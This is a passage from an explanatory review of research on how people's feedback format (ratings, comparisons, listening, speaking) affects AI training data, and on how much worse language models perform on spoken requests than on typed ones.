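| Translations, English to German | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Chinese paintings | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The gap is sizeable only for the paintings, and differences in how the experts used the rating scale help to explain it. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their shares of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. A choice between two paintings does not depend on what a person means by a 3. The advantage of comparing was largest for overall quality and smallest for colour. However, the experts always rated the paintings first, so they already knew them when they made the comparisons.

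The comparisons also took about 108 hours in total, while the ratings took about 7. Each group of 50 paintings needed 50 ratings per expert but 612 comparisons. In the time spent on comparisons, about 15 times as many experts could have rated the paintings, and their average would also have been more reliable. The difference should be much smaller for chatbot data in which each prompt has only two answers, since one comparison then replaces just two ratings.

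Song and colleagues tested a third arrangement, where translators saw two translations together and marked the errors in both. Agreement rose to 0.25 for Chinese to English and 0.36 for English to German, the highest of the three arrangements. When the same error appeared in both translations, translators marked it in the same place 68% and 79% of the time, up from 27% and 45% when they saw one translation at a time. So seeing alternatives together can help even when the task is to mark errors. Picking the better translation cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time.

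Ratings and choices are not interchangeable. In the study by Dsouza and Kovatchev, people's choices matched those implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time. The crowd workers in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) rarely changed their rating within a session. When the researchers also asked them to compare each answer with the previous one, 70% of the responses favoured the current answer, which the researchers considered a strong bias.

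Better agreement matters less if the resulting reward models are equally good. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models trained on ratings with models trained on choices between the same chatbot answers. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, the best ratings model scored 93.0 out of 100. Models trained only on choices scored between 91.5 and 92.7, and one trained on ratings first and then choices scored 93.7. Annotators rated both answers just before choosing between them, so rating them may have improved the choices.

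### Adding strength or reasons to a choice

Annotators can record how strongly they prefer an answer in the same click by choosing "slightly better" or "much better". In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 73.9% of the cases they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". In the choice formula, strong preferences seem to have a higher β. When Wang and colleagues gave strong preferences more weight in training, the RewardBench score rose from 91.5 to 92.7, although another formula that used strength brought no gain.

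Written reasons take more effort, and in the same study they did not improve results. A model trained to write out the annotator's reasons before naming the better answer scored 88.1, while one trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0. In the later *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), one model drafts an answer, a second, trained on human comments, criticises it, and a third, trained on human edits, revises it. Producing more drafts, comments and revisions improved results on a chatbot benchmark. Written explanations may therefore be worth collecting when a model will use them to revise answers, even if they add little to a reward score.

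### Choosing the length and detail of a task

People can still tire when they only have to give simple labels. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in seven batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. For two of the three, runs of five or more became more common from the fifth batch onwards, when agreement also fell most steeply. They may have been labelling without paying attention, but three people are a small sample, and the later texts may have differed from the earlier ones.

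Developers often cannot check afterwards whether tiredness affected the feedback, because RLHF datasets usually lack records of time on task, breaks and workload, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Tiredness that pushes all raters the same way, for example towards shorter answers, would bias the data rather than add random error.

Free-text feedback makes most sense in short sessions and when the details matter. Corrections suit longer sessions in which errors have definite fixes, and a language model can turn the corrections into sentences later. Yes/no feedback is reasonable when a project needs many judgments and a simple verdict is enough.

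Free text stayed ahead for 75 descriptions, but that limit does not apply to every task, because a page-long chatbot answer takes far more reading than a sentence about a video. A designer can look for the limit in a particular task by spreading items with known answers through a pilot session and noting when accuracy starts to fall. To see whether the extra detail was worth its cost, the designer can then give each method the same number of paid hours and test the resulting models without human comments in the prompt.

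## What changes when people speak and listen instead of typing and reading?

A person can listen to a system's output instead of reading it, and can respond by talking instead of typing. Most experiments change only one of these. In the preference studies below, people listen to answers and then click, while in the picture description studies they look at an image and talk. None of these studies compares spoken verdicts with clicked ones. How models handle spoken requests is a separate question.

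### The same answers, read or heard

Broukhim and colleagues had 94 raters compare pairs of chatbot answers; 48 read the answers and 46 listened to the same words. The researchers took the 100 prompts and their answers from PRISM, a public collection of rated chatbot conversations, and turned the answers into speech with a synthetic voice. Both groups read the earlier conversation as text and received the two answers one after the other. They rated each answer on a slider from 1 to 100, then picked a winner or declared a tie. Listeners had to play each answer to the end before they could replay it.

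Listeners took an average of 136 seconds per trial and readers took 79, although the two groups found the task about equally difficult. The ICCs of 0.81 for listening and 0.74 for reading are both based on about nine raters per answer. But in the time nine people need to read a pair of answers, only about five can listen to it, and five listeners would have an ICC of about 0.70 by the usual formula for averaged ratings. Listening therefore has no clear advantage in reliability for the same number of paid hours.

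When listeners declared a preference, their two ratings differed by an average of 27.9 points, compared with 41.7 for readers. The median gap was 20 points for listeners and 34 for readers, so developers who convert ratings into choices and count gaps under 30 points as ties would discard more than half of the listeners' declared preferences but fewer than half of the readers'.

Longer answers earned higher ratings in both formats, but the effect was larger in text. An increase of one standard deviation in length added 4.9 points for readers and 3.5 for listeners, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045). Broukhim and colleagues suggest that readers, unlike listeners, can see at a glance how long an answer is and skim it.

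The second answer also scored about 2.6 points higher than the first. This recency effect did not differ significantly between the formats, so it seems to come from presenting answers one at a time. Developers can avoid it in text by showing the answers side by side. They can't play two recordings at once, so they have to vary the order and average the scores.

The largest disagreements between readers and listeners show how the format can matter. When a user asked for an interesting fact about fish, one answer gave three facts and the other gave one. Readers preferred the three facts (82 points to 48), but listeners preferred the single fact (91 to 58), and one listener complained that the longer answer had gone off course. For another prompt, one answer recommended something to watch, then continued with an invented conversation. Readers rated it about the same as the other answer (68 to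 66), perhaps because they could skip the extra text, while listeners rated it much lower (34 to 75). These are extreme cases picked from 100 prompts.

### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Readers and listeners gave the higher average rating to the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, close to the 50 expected by chance. This could mean that people want different things from spoken and written answers, or that each group's ratings were too noisy to show which answer it preferred.

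Broukhim and colleagues checked this on 30 of the prompts by repeatedly splitting each group of raters in half at random and comparing the halves' winners. The halves agreed on 54% of prompts in the reading group and 56% in the listening group. Readers therefore agreed with other readers hardly more often than with listeners. The check is rough, because each half contains only four or five raters per answer and the margin of error is wide (43% to 67% for readers). Still, it means the 53% figure alone cannot show that the format changed anyone's mind.

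This is compatible with an ICC of 0.74 or 0.81 because the ICC is calculated over all 200 answers, so it also reflects differences between prompts. If everyone likes both answers to one prompt and dislikes both answers to another, the ICC goes up even if they don't agree on which answer in either pair is better. Training a reward model on pairs requires agreement on which answer is better.

The individual ratings give better evidence of a real effect. For each person and prompt, the researchers took the difference between the two ratings and tested whether the effect of listening on that difference varied across prompts. It did (p < 0.001), with a standard deviation of about 13 points. So the format does change some preferences, but the data don't show how many winners it changes. The winner differed for 68% of prompts that needed the previous turn of the conversation to make sense, compared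 with 35% of self-contained prompts. Perhaps listeners found it harder to connect a spoken answer to a conversation they had read.

The choice of voice could also be responsible, so the researchers had new listeners test three other voices on 30 prompts. They also replaced the written conversation history with a spoken one on a second set of 30 prompts, which partly overlapped with the first.

| Prompts | What people read or heard | Average rating gap behind a declared preference |
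|---|---|---|
| First set | Text | 41.4 |
| First set | Original voice | 29.3 |
| First set | Male voice, same software | 28.1 |
| First set | Second female voice, different software | 26.1 |
| First set | Most expressive voice | 36.7 |
| Second set | Text | 31.9 |
| Second set | Original voice, written history | 19.0 |
| Second set | Original voice, history in the same voice | 16.5 |
| Second set | Original voice, history with a separate voice for the user | 29.1 |

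The smaller gap appeared again with two of the new voices, so it is not specific to one voice or one group of listeners. The gap was closer to the text result with the most expressive voice, and when the two speakers in the history had different voices. A flat delivery may therefore make answers seem more alike. However, the expressive voice also spoke faster and came from different software, and its result did not differ significantly from either text or the original voice after correction for multiple comparisons. The figure of 16.5 is weak evidence because 10 of the 22 people in that group used only a narrow part of the rating scale.

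Developers who collect spoken preferences with a single synthetic voice therefore partly measure reactions to that voice. Real speech adds hesitation, emotion and background noise, which none of these recordings contained.

### Predicting listeners with AI raters

Listening takes longer than reading, so it would be useful if a model could do some of the listening. Broukhim and colleagues had models from three families rate the same answers and compared the models' average ratings with people's. For the audio, they used versions that process sound directly.

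| Model family | Correlation with people, audio | Correlation with people, text | Average error, audio | Average error, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.69 | 12.3 points | 14.3 points |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.71 | 0.48 | 13.6 points | 20.1 points |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Flash | 0.72 | 0.63 | 12.3 points | 18.5 points |

All three families came closer to people's ratings in audio. But an error of 12 points on a single answer is large when, in half of the listeners' declared preferences, the two answers' ratings differed by 20 points or less. Predicting that an answer will score about 75 is also easier than predicting which of two good answers people will prefer.

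The models may be more useful for deciding how many human raters to assign to each prompt. When a model gave the two answers very different scores, people tended to agree with one another. In the fifth of prompts where the model's scores differed most, a single human rating picked the same winner as the whole panel in 76% of audio cases and 78% of text cases. In the fifth where they differed least, the figures were 52% for audio and 49% for text. The researchers suggest using two raters instead of three for the prompts where the scores differ most. This saves a third of the cost on those prompts, or about 7% overall, since they are a fifth of the total.

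### Training a model on judgments made by ear

In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024) studied what makes an answer suitable for a voice assistant. GPT-4 answered 80 questions, and three people scored each answer from 0 to 2 on six qualities, in writing and in speech.

| Quality | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
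| Accuracy | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Only the last three scores fell significantly, and the main complaints were too much information and too many words. Broukhim and colleagues found that listeners still gave longer answers higher ratings. Both findings can be true because the studies asked different questions. A listener who is asked about length can call an answer too long and still think it better than a less detailed one.

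Cho and colleagues then collected about 20,000 preferences from annotators who heard two answers in full, without seeing the text, before choosing one. The answers came from several models and instructions, so that some suited speech much better than others. The researchers used these choices to train two small open models, Falcon 7B and OLMo 7B, with both RLHF and DPO, which gave similar results. They also tried a simpler method. Drawing on advice from radio producers, they prompted the models to use simple sentences, avoid lists and symbols, and offer only the first few steps of a long procedure. A stronger version of the prompt added sample answers.

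New listeners judged 60 pairs of answers for each comparison. Every method beat the original model, with a win rate 13.5 to 56.7 percentage points higher. The combination of DPO and the prompt with samples did best overall, and its answers won or tied in about three quarters of comparisons with the original models (the paper gives both 75.3% and 76.2%). It also beat the same prompt without training, by 19.2 points for OLMo and 10 points for Falcon. Falcon's lead amounts to only six of the 60 pairs, so the benefit of training over prompting alone is uncertain for that model.

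Shorter answers were only part of the improvement. OLMo's average answer fell from 211 words to 96, but Falcon's rose from 45 to 51 and became easier to read. Brevity could also count against a model. On a question about which nation had once ruled Goa, the trained Falcon answered only "Portugal" and lost to a longer GPT-4 answer that added related information.

With prompting, GPT-4's answers won or tied in 88.3% of comparisons with its unprompted ones. But even with sample answers, 13.6% of its answers still contained lists or unpronounceable symbols, compared with 1.2% for the trained Falcon. Training may therefore make a model more consistent in ways that a win rate doesn't measure.

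Cho and colleagues did not train a model on readers' judgments of the same 20,000 pairs, so their experiment cannot show how much the listening itself contributed. Readers told to imagine a voice assistant might have rejected most of the same lists and long-winded answers, and in much less time.

### Summaries written after listening

Listening also changes what people write. For *Speech vs. Transcript*, Sharma, Shon and colleagues (2024) had experts summarise 1,002 two-minute excerpts from radio interviews. For each excerpt, two experts worked from the recording and two from an accurate transcript.

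| Measure | After reading | After listening |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 79 words | 57 words |
| Overlap with the names, places, dates and similar items in the source (0–100) | 33.6 | 26.2 |
| Automatic score for factual consistency (0–100) | 82.7 | 84.6 |
| Similarity in wording between the two experts' summaries (0–100) | 24.9 | 29.0 |
| Judges who found it more representative of the source | 49% | 21% |
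| Judges who found it more factually consistent | 40% | 23% |

Listeners wrote shorter summaries with fewer specifics, probably because a name is easier to find again in a transcript than in a recording. Their summaries were also more alike, which suggests they settled on the same main points.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that listeners produce more factually consistent summaries than readers, but the evidence is weak. Listeners' summaries scored less than two points higher on the automatic measure. When 15 human judges compared summaries of 30 recordings, they more often found the readers' summaries more consistent, as did ChatGPT. The human judges checked the summaries against a written transcript, which may have helped the readers, but the results do not show a clear advantage for either group.

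Transcripts remained useful even when they contained mistakes. For about 100 of the recordings, experts also wrote summaries from automatic transcripts with recognition errors. These summaries scored 30.2 for overlap with the names and other items in the source, compared with 35.2 for accurate transcripts and 26.3 for listening. The researchers had excluded recordings on which the speech recogniser got more than a quarter of the words wrong, so listening could score higher than transcripts with more errors.

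The same comparison failed with crowd workers. Their summaries were about the same length after reading (75 words) as after listening (77 words). Some appeared to have been written by a chatbot, so a written summary does not prove that anyone listened to the recording.

### Describing pictures aloud

A spoken contribution is harder to fake than a typed one. This was one reason Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Molmo and PixMo*, collected image descriptions by voice to train Molmo, a family of open models that process images and text. Annotators who type long descriptions tend to mention only a few obvious things, take a long time, and may paste in text from a chatbot. The researchers instead asked people to talk about each image for at least 60 seconds, and later 90, with seven questions to guide them. They kept each recording as proof that the annotator had spoken the description.

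The method builds on earlier work at Google, *Connecting Vision and Language with Localized Narratives* (Pont-Tuset, Uijlings and colleagues, 2019), in which 156 professional annotators described 848,749 images aloud while moving the mouse over whatever they were talking about. The timing of the voice and mouse links each word to a place in the image. Speaking took 40.4 seconds per image. Because speech recognition made too many mistakes at the time, annotators then typed out their own recordings, which took another 104.3 seconds.

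The descriptions averaged 36.5 words, compared with 10.5 for the typed captions in COCO, a widely used image collection. In a sample of 100 descriptions, 98.0% of the nouns and verbs fitted the image. The typed transcripts left out 3.3% of the words, added 2.2% that nobody had said, and had typing errors in 1.1%. These figures cover only the annotations left after software discarded the 23.5% whose typed and automatic transcripts differed too much. Such a filter removes careless typing, but also good work from people whose accents the speech recogniser handles badly.

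Speech can also speed up simple labelling. To label an object in COCO, annotators had to find its symbol in a two-level menu and drag it onto the image. In *Fast Object Class Labelling via Speech* (2018), Gygli and Ferrari had annotators say the objects' names instead. In their follow-up, *Efficient Object Annotation via Speaking and Pointing* (2019), annotators name an object while drawing its bounding box, so naming it adds no extra time. Free descriptions make poorer labels, because people use ambiguous names and mention things that the image does not show.

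By the time of PixMo, automatic transcription was good enough to replace the typing. A language model then merged several transcripts for the same image, or tidied up a single one. Deitke and colleagues collected descriptions of 712,000 images this way, averaging 196 words each. They report that people gave far more detail in less time than when typing, but they give no figures for typing. The minimum speaking time and the seven questions must also account for some of the length. In a human preference test at the time, the largest Molmo model ranked second to GPT-4o. Spoken descriptions can therefore be used to train a strong model, though typed ones might have worked too.

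Raw speech needs this tidying because people cannot restructure a spoken sentence before it comes out, as *Presentation and Analysis of a Multimodal Dataset for Grounded Language Learning* (2020) points out. *Who are you referring to?* (2022), which reuses the Google descriptions, calls them very noisy and filters out stock phrases such as "in this image" and "we can see". A language model can tidy transcripts quickly, but it may also add things the speaker never said. The Molmo researchers trained on both the raw transcripts and the tidied captions.

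Later projects have extended the method to new material. *Connecting Vision and Language with Video Localized Narratives* (2023) uses speaking and pointing to annotate video. Annotators are told to talk slowly and to stop speaking while moving the mouse between objects, which helps link words to the right places but gives up some of the speed of speech.

Lin, Ghorpade and colleagues (2025), in *DenseAnnotate*, collected spoken descriptions of images and 3D scenes from more than 1,000 people in 20 languages. Their software keeps both the automatic transcript and the annotator's edited version, because large differences between the two can reveal pasted text. They report a 54% improvement in a model's understanding of 3D scenes, with accuracy on multiple-choice questions rising from 37.2% to 57.3%. The lower score came from a model trained on one sixty-fourth of the same data, so the gain shows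 the value of more of these descriptions but not whether speaking works better than typing.

*Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of speaking against typing, with eight participants. Describing an image took 117 seconds by voice and 199 by keyboard, and the spoken descriptions contained 13.5 more details. A detail is an object paired with an attribute, such as a blue tennis court. People produced 0.40 details per second when talking and 0.17 when typing.

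That is a little over twice the rate, although Shen and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which people spoke three times as fast as they typed (161 words per minute against 53). Much of an annotator's work is looking at the image and deciding what to mention, which speech does not speed up. The annotators in the Google project spoke only about 54 words per minute while pointing with the mouse.

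The same study found that people took in information better by reading than by listening. Participants read other people's notes in 55 seconds and understood them with 100% accuracy, while listening took 70 seconds, with 94% accuracy. Shen and colleagues therefore designed a process that uses each channel where it is faster. The first person describes the image aloud, and each later person reads the description so far and says only what is missing. This produced 36.7 details per image, compared with 33.6 when people worked independently.

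A model trained to match images with text found the right match 41.1% of the time with these descriptions, instead of 40.5%. That comparison tests the whole process, not speech alone. To find out whether speaking produces better training data, researchers would have to ask one group to speak their descriptions and another to type them, pay both for the same number of hours, and train the same model on each set.

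## Does a model answer differently when the same request is spoken rather than typed?

AI systems often give a worse answer to the same question when it is spoken rather than typed. How much worse depends on how hard the question is and how the system turns sound into an answer. Researchers call the difference in performance between two channels the modality gap.

### Three routes from voice to answer

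*Introducing GPT‑Live* (OpenAI, 2026) describes three designs that OpenAI has used for its voice products. The original ChatGPT Voice was a cascade, in which one model transcribed the speech, a language model answered the transcript, and a third model read the answer aloud. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, took in and produced sound within a single model, which reduced the delay. The model still had to wait for its turn, and because it treated silence as the end of the user's turn, it could interrupt a user who paused to think. GPT-Live, released on 8 July 2026, listens and talks at the same time (known as full duplex). It passes harder questions to a separate text model and continues the conversation meanwhile.

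A transcript drops the tone of voice and may change the words. A model that processes sound directly can pick up the tone, but it may reason less well from speech than from text. If a voice model delegates hard questions to another model, it can also misjudge which questions are too hard for it.

### What a transcript does to a question

Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, automatically altered written benchmark questions in 17 ways. Eleven alterations imitated speech and transcription, and six imitated slips on a QWERTY keyboard. Five open models answered the original and altered versions of up to 200 questions from each of six benchmarks: three sets of maths word problems, one set of programming tasks and two multiple-choice tests.

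| Change to the question | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewritten as a prepared talk | 4.1% |
| Rewritten as casual speech | 7.4% |
| Casual speech with "um" and similar fillers removed | 7.6% |
| Casual speech tidied by a language model (two models tried) | 7.0% and 8.1% |
| Casual speech compressed by a language model | 24.1% |
| **Average of the six speech versions** | **9.7%** |
| **Average of the six typing errors** | **3.0%** |

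These losses are relative, so a fall from 50% to 45% would count as 10%. The speech versions lowered scores by an average of 6.2 percentage points. Compression accounts for much of that drop, and without it the average relative loss is 6.8%. Compression also changed the meaning of some questions, and the resulting losses should not be attributed to the answering model. On questions whose meaning an AI judge considered unchanged, the loss was 14.9% for compression and 7.4% for the speech versions as a group.

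Fillers are only a small part of the problem. Adding them to a clean written question lowered performance by 4.4%, but deleting them from casual speech brought no improvement. Casual speech was about two thirds longer than the original and ran its sentences together with commas, and deleting the fillers didn't change this structure. The prepared talk had proper sentences and lowered performance about half as much as casual speech did.

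On maths and programming, models scored 6 to 7 points lower on the speech versions than on the versions with typing errors, and this held for every model on every benchmark. The multiple-choice tests showed no clear difference. Hu and colleagues conclude that the channel matters when a model has to construct the answer itself. Perhaps a list of options helps a model recover from a partial misunderstanding.

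They explain the losses by how many of a question's original tokens survive. Tokens are the words and word fragments into which a model splits text. For example, a question might read "Maya had 12 eggs and used a third of them. How many are left?" Putting "um" after "eggs" adds a token but keeps the original ones, while compressing it to "Remaining eggs: 12 less one third" replaces most of them. Across 18 alterations, the change in accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of original tokens that survived, but only −0.28 with the share of new tokens. Compressed questions kept 52.1% of their tokens, while questions with a few words swapped for others that sound the same kept 99.0% and showed no measurable loss in accuracy.

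The correlation is strong, but it does not prove that lost tokens cause the errors. A rewrite that removes half the tokens can easily remove a fact as well, and the analysis does not separate the two effects. Lost tokens also do not explain all of the errors. Questions with added fillers kept 94.7% of their tokens, but scores on them still fell by 2.6 points.

Giving a model time to reason helped with typing errors but hardly at all with speech. Hu and colleagues tested this with one model, Qwen3-8B, on 164 maths problems. Randomly replaced letters lowered accuracy by 7.3 points without reasoning but caused no measurable loss with it. Reasoning only reduced the loss from casual speech from 6.4 to 5.5 points, and the loss from compression grew from 27.0 to 33.5. A model can often work out what a misspelt word was meant to be, but it cannot restore a detail that the rewrite left out. Light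 extra training on altered questions either left the loss from casual speech in place or lowered accuracy on clean questions.

These experiments used no audio. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, rewrote most of the questions in a spoken style, so the results don't include real speech recognition errors. A commercial dictation tool with a better model might also compress speech more faithfully. The models that answered the questions were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues warn against applying the figures to leading assistants. Their advice still seems sound that dictation software should remove hesitations sparingly and not restructure what the user said.

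### Speech that goes straight into the model

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, defined the voice reasoning gap as the average difference between the best text accuracy and the best voice accuracy on the same tasks. To measure it, they built a benchmark, VERA, from 2,931 existing test questions, which they reworded for speech and had a synthetic voice read aloud. They tested 12 voice systems. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-realtime with two of the company's text models and with LiveAnswer, a cascade the researchers built.

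| Questions | GPT-5, text | GPT-4o, text | GPT-realtime, voice | LiveAnswer, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 74.8% | 10.4% | 6.1% | 59.1% |
| Hard web research | 12.3% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 13.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.2% | 21.7% | 13.0% | 31.7% |
| Details in long documents | 80.8% | 12.2% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Short factual questions | 48.3% | 37.5% | 27.4% | 31.0% |
| **Average** | **51.7%** | **16.5%** | **11.3%** | **27.0%** |

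Most of the 68.7-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-realtime on competition maths, the study's best-known result, probably has little to do with sound. GPT-4o, an older model, also got almost all of these problems wrong in text, and the gap between it and GPT-realtime is only 4.3 points. GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers. Both text models also had web search in this test, and GPT-realtime did not.

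Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of speaking rather than typing. They chose the strongest text models for comparison because a voice model is built for speed even when it receives text. Their figure is therefore a fair estimate of what people gave up in late 2025 by talking to a voice system instead of typing to the best text model. ChatGPT users faced a similar choice until July 2026 because, as the software developer Willison (2026) points out, its voice mode ran on a GPT-4o-era model until then.

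The LiveAnswer cascade supports this reading. It transcribed the question, had GPT-5 work on it and used a faster model to narrate the result. This closed about three quarters of the gap on maths. But the narrator introduced contradictions and failed almost completely when the answer had to match a text exactly. LiveAnswer also took an average of 10.5 seconds to start speaking, mostly because of transcription.

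### Why some voice models score 97%

By contrast, the best voice models score almost perfectly on Big Bench Audio, a much easier test. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released it with the article *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024). Its 1,000 spoken questions are split equally among four tasks: judging whether an argument is valid, working out whether a walk ends where it began, counting objects, and following a chain of people who call one another liars. At the time, GPT-4o scored 92% with text and 66% when both question and answer were spoken. By June 2026, the best voice model had reached 97.1%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). In late November, the top entry on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* scored 99.8%.

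Most of the gap between 97% and VERA's 6% comes from differences in the questions. The August 2025 version of GPT-realtime scores 83.3% on Big Bench Audio. Three of that benchmark's four question groups have only two possible answers, so guessing would get about half of those right, while guessing is nearly useless in competition maths.

The rest reflects real progress, partly from letting voice models reason before they speak. On the same leaderboard, GPT-Realtime-2 scores 71.8% with minimal reasoning and 96.6% with high reasoning. Lin and colleagues found no benefit from extra thinking, but their evidence came from Audio Flamingo 3, a weak open model that solved none of the maths problems with or without it.

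Measuring the gap between speech and text requires both scores for the same model. A spoken score of 97% leaves little room for a gap on these puzzles, but it does not show whether there is one on harder questions or longer tasks. In June 2026, the best voice model completed only 52.1% of simulated customer-service calls, in which it had to follow company policy and change bookings or orders correctly. The highest figure listed in late November was 82.8%, but Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* says that scores from the newer version of this test are not comparable with the earlier ones.

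### Where the gap comes from

The cleanest way to study the effect of speech is to give the same model the same question in text and in speech. In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used two methods to train each of four text models to understand speech. On spoken questions, the trained models scored on average 25% below the original text models. The researchers attribute a drop of 8.79% to the training, which also made the models worse at text, and a further 16.46% to giving the trained models speech instead of text.

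The size of the gap varies greatly from task to task. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models, including Qwen2.5-Omni. On chains of statements about who is lying, Qwen2.5-Omni got 89.6% right from text but only 52.0% from speech, which is close to chance. On navigation puzzles it scored 58.0% either way. Transcribing the audio first didn't always help. It raised the model's score on the whole set of puzzles from 59.9% to 67.4%, but on general-knowledge questions the model scored 59.2% from transcripts and 70.2% from direct speech.

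A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and Hsu and colleagues also looked at where in that series spoken and written questions diverge. In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, the internal representations of the two versions became similar in the middle layers. But in the last layers, which determine the answer, the correct option stood out more clearly in one version than in the other. Making a model represent speech more like text may therefore not be enough to make its answers match. In a third model, Qwen2-Audio, the representations never became very similar.

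One possible cause is that speech takes up many more tokens than the same words in writing, which spreads the model's attention more thinly. Qwen2.5-Omni solved 61 of the 178 puzzles it had previously solved only from text when the recordings were played 1.2 times as fast, and 68 when silences were cut out. Overall accuracy rose by only about 2 points in each case, so the changes must also have made some right answers wrong. Hsu and colleagues do not rule out the simpler explanation that the models' training included too little speech that required reasoning.

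Speaking the answer can also reduce accuracy. Lin and colleagues suggest that a voice model has to commit early because it cannot take back what it has already said, whereas a text model can work through a problem and revise before answering. The first Big Bench Audio results fit this idea. Accuracy was 92% when the question and answer were both text, 74% when only the answer was spoken, and 66% when both were spoken. Most of the drop appeared with spoken output alone, although the text and voice results came from different versions of GPT-4o.

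Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with audio than with text alone on questions where stress, pauses, emotion or background noise could affect the answer. Part of that difference came from how the model formatted its answers.

### Training that narrows the gap

In *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) present TextPro-SLM, a system that converts speech into a transcript and a compact numerical summary of how the person spoke. The language model receives both, so its input looks almost like ordinary text. It learns to give the answers the original text model would give, and to recognise features such as emotion and age from the summary.

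*Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning without changing the model's design. Its method, TARS, rewards a model for answering spoken questions correctly. It also rewards the model when its internal states and finished response resemble those it produces for the same question in text, so the model can still learn when all its answers to a spoken question are wrong.

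| Model | Questions | Text | Speech | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Six general tests | 83.2% | 80.1% | 3.1 |
| TextPro-SLM | Six general tests | 83.2% | 82.5% | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | School and college maths | 81.3% | 61.6% | 19.7 |
| TextPro-SLM | School and college maths | 81.3% | 76.3% | 5.0 |
| Phi-4-MM before TARS | Two knowledge and reasoning tests | 78.4% | 63.2% | 15.2 |
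| Phi-4-MM after TARS | Two knowledge and reasoning tests | 83.8% | 79.8% | 4.0 |

The rows for TextPro-SLM and TARS are not directly comparable because Cui and colleagues take the text score from the original language model, while Wang and colleagues take it from the speech model itself. After TARS, Phi-4-MM answered spoken questions about as well as its base text model had answered written ones, but its own text score rose too, so a gap of 4 points remains. TARS also raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on speech from 71.3% to 76.8%.

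With both methods, most of the remaining difficulty is in the hardest material. On college maths, TextPro-SLM was still 10.9 points behind text, compared with 32.6 for Qwen2.5-Omni. The models answered in text, so these results do not show whether the improvement would hold if they had to answer in speech.

### Handing hard questions to a text model

GPT-Live avoids part of the problem by leaving the harder reasoning to a text model, which at launch was GPT-5.5. Since September 2026, developers have been able to connect GPT-Live-1 to GPT-6 Astra or another company's model, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

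OpenAI's launch results, reported in the newsletter The Batch in *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, include two of the benchmarks from which VERA took its questions. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2% and Advanced Voice Mode 45.3%. On BrowseComp, which requires difficult web research, they scored 75.2% and 0.7%.

These are large improvements for people who use ChatGPT by voice, but they do not show that the gap between voice and text has closed, because OpenAI compared the new system with its old voice mode and not with GPT-5.5 answering the same questions in text. The results also cannot be treated as a new run of VERA. GPT-5 scored only 12.3% on VERA's web questions in text, so the conditions must have been quite different.

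Delegation also has to be quick. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that the voice model can fill a short wait but not an arbitrarily long one. OpenAI therefore prepares the text model at the start of each conversation and adjusts its reasoning effort and output limits to get faster replies. Because listeners are impatient, spoken answers may be less accurate than those the text model could give with more time.

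The voice model also determines which requests to pass to a second model. On Big Bench Audio, GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra scores 90.1%, while GPT-Realtime-2.1, an OpenAI voice model without this kind of delegation, scores 95.8% on its high setting. One possible reason for the lower score is that GPT-Live-1 answers some puzzles itself when it should pass them on.

### When the words and the voice disagree

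Accuracy tests use questions whose meaning is entirely in the words. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, studied calls in which the words pointed to one action and the voice to another. They tested GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Qwen3.5 Omni, with five runs for each combination of system, call and delivery:

- An emergency dispatcher rings back after a dropped call. The caller says that everything is fine, but is crying.
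- A bank officer checks a transfer of $8,400. The caller approves it in a frightened voice.
- A charity recruiter asks for volunteers. The caller agrees enthusiastically, but with obvious sarcasm.

The systems ended all 20 calls with the crying person, approved 19 of the 20 transfers and signed up all 20 sarcastic volunteers. They made nearly identical decisions when the caller sounded calm or sincere.

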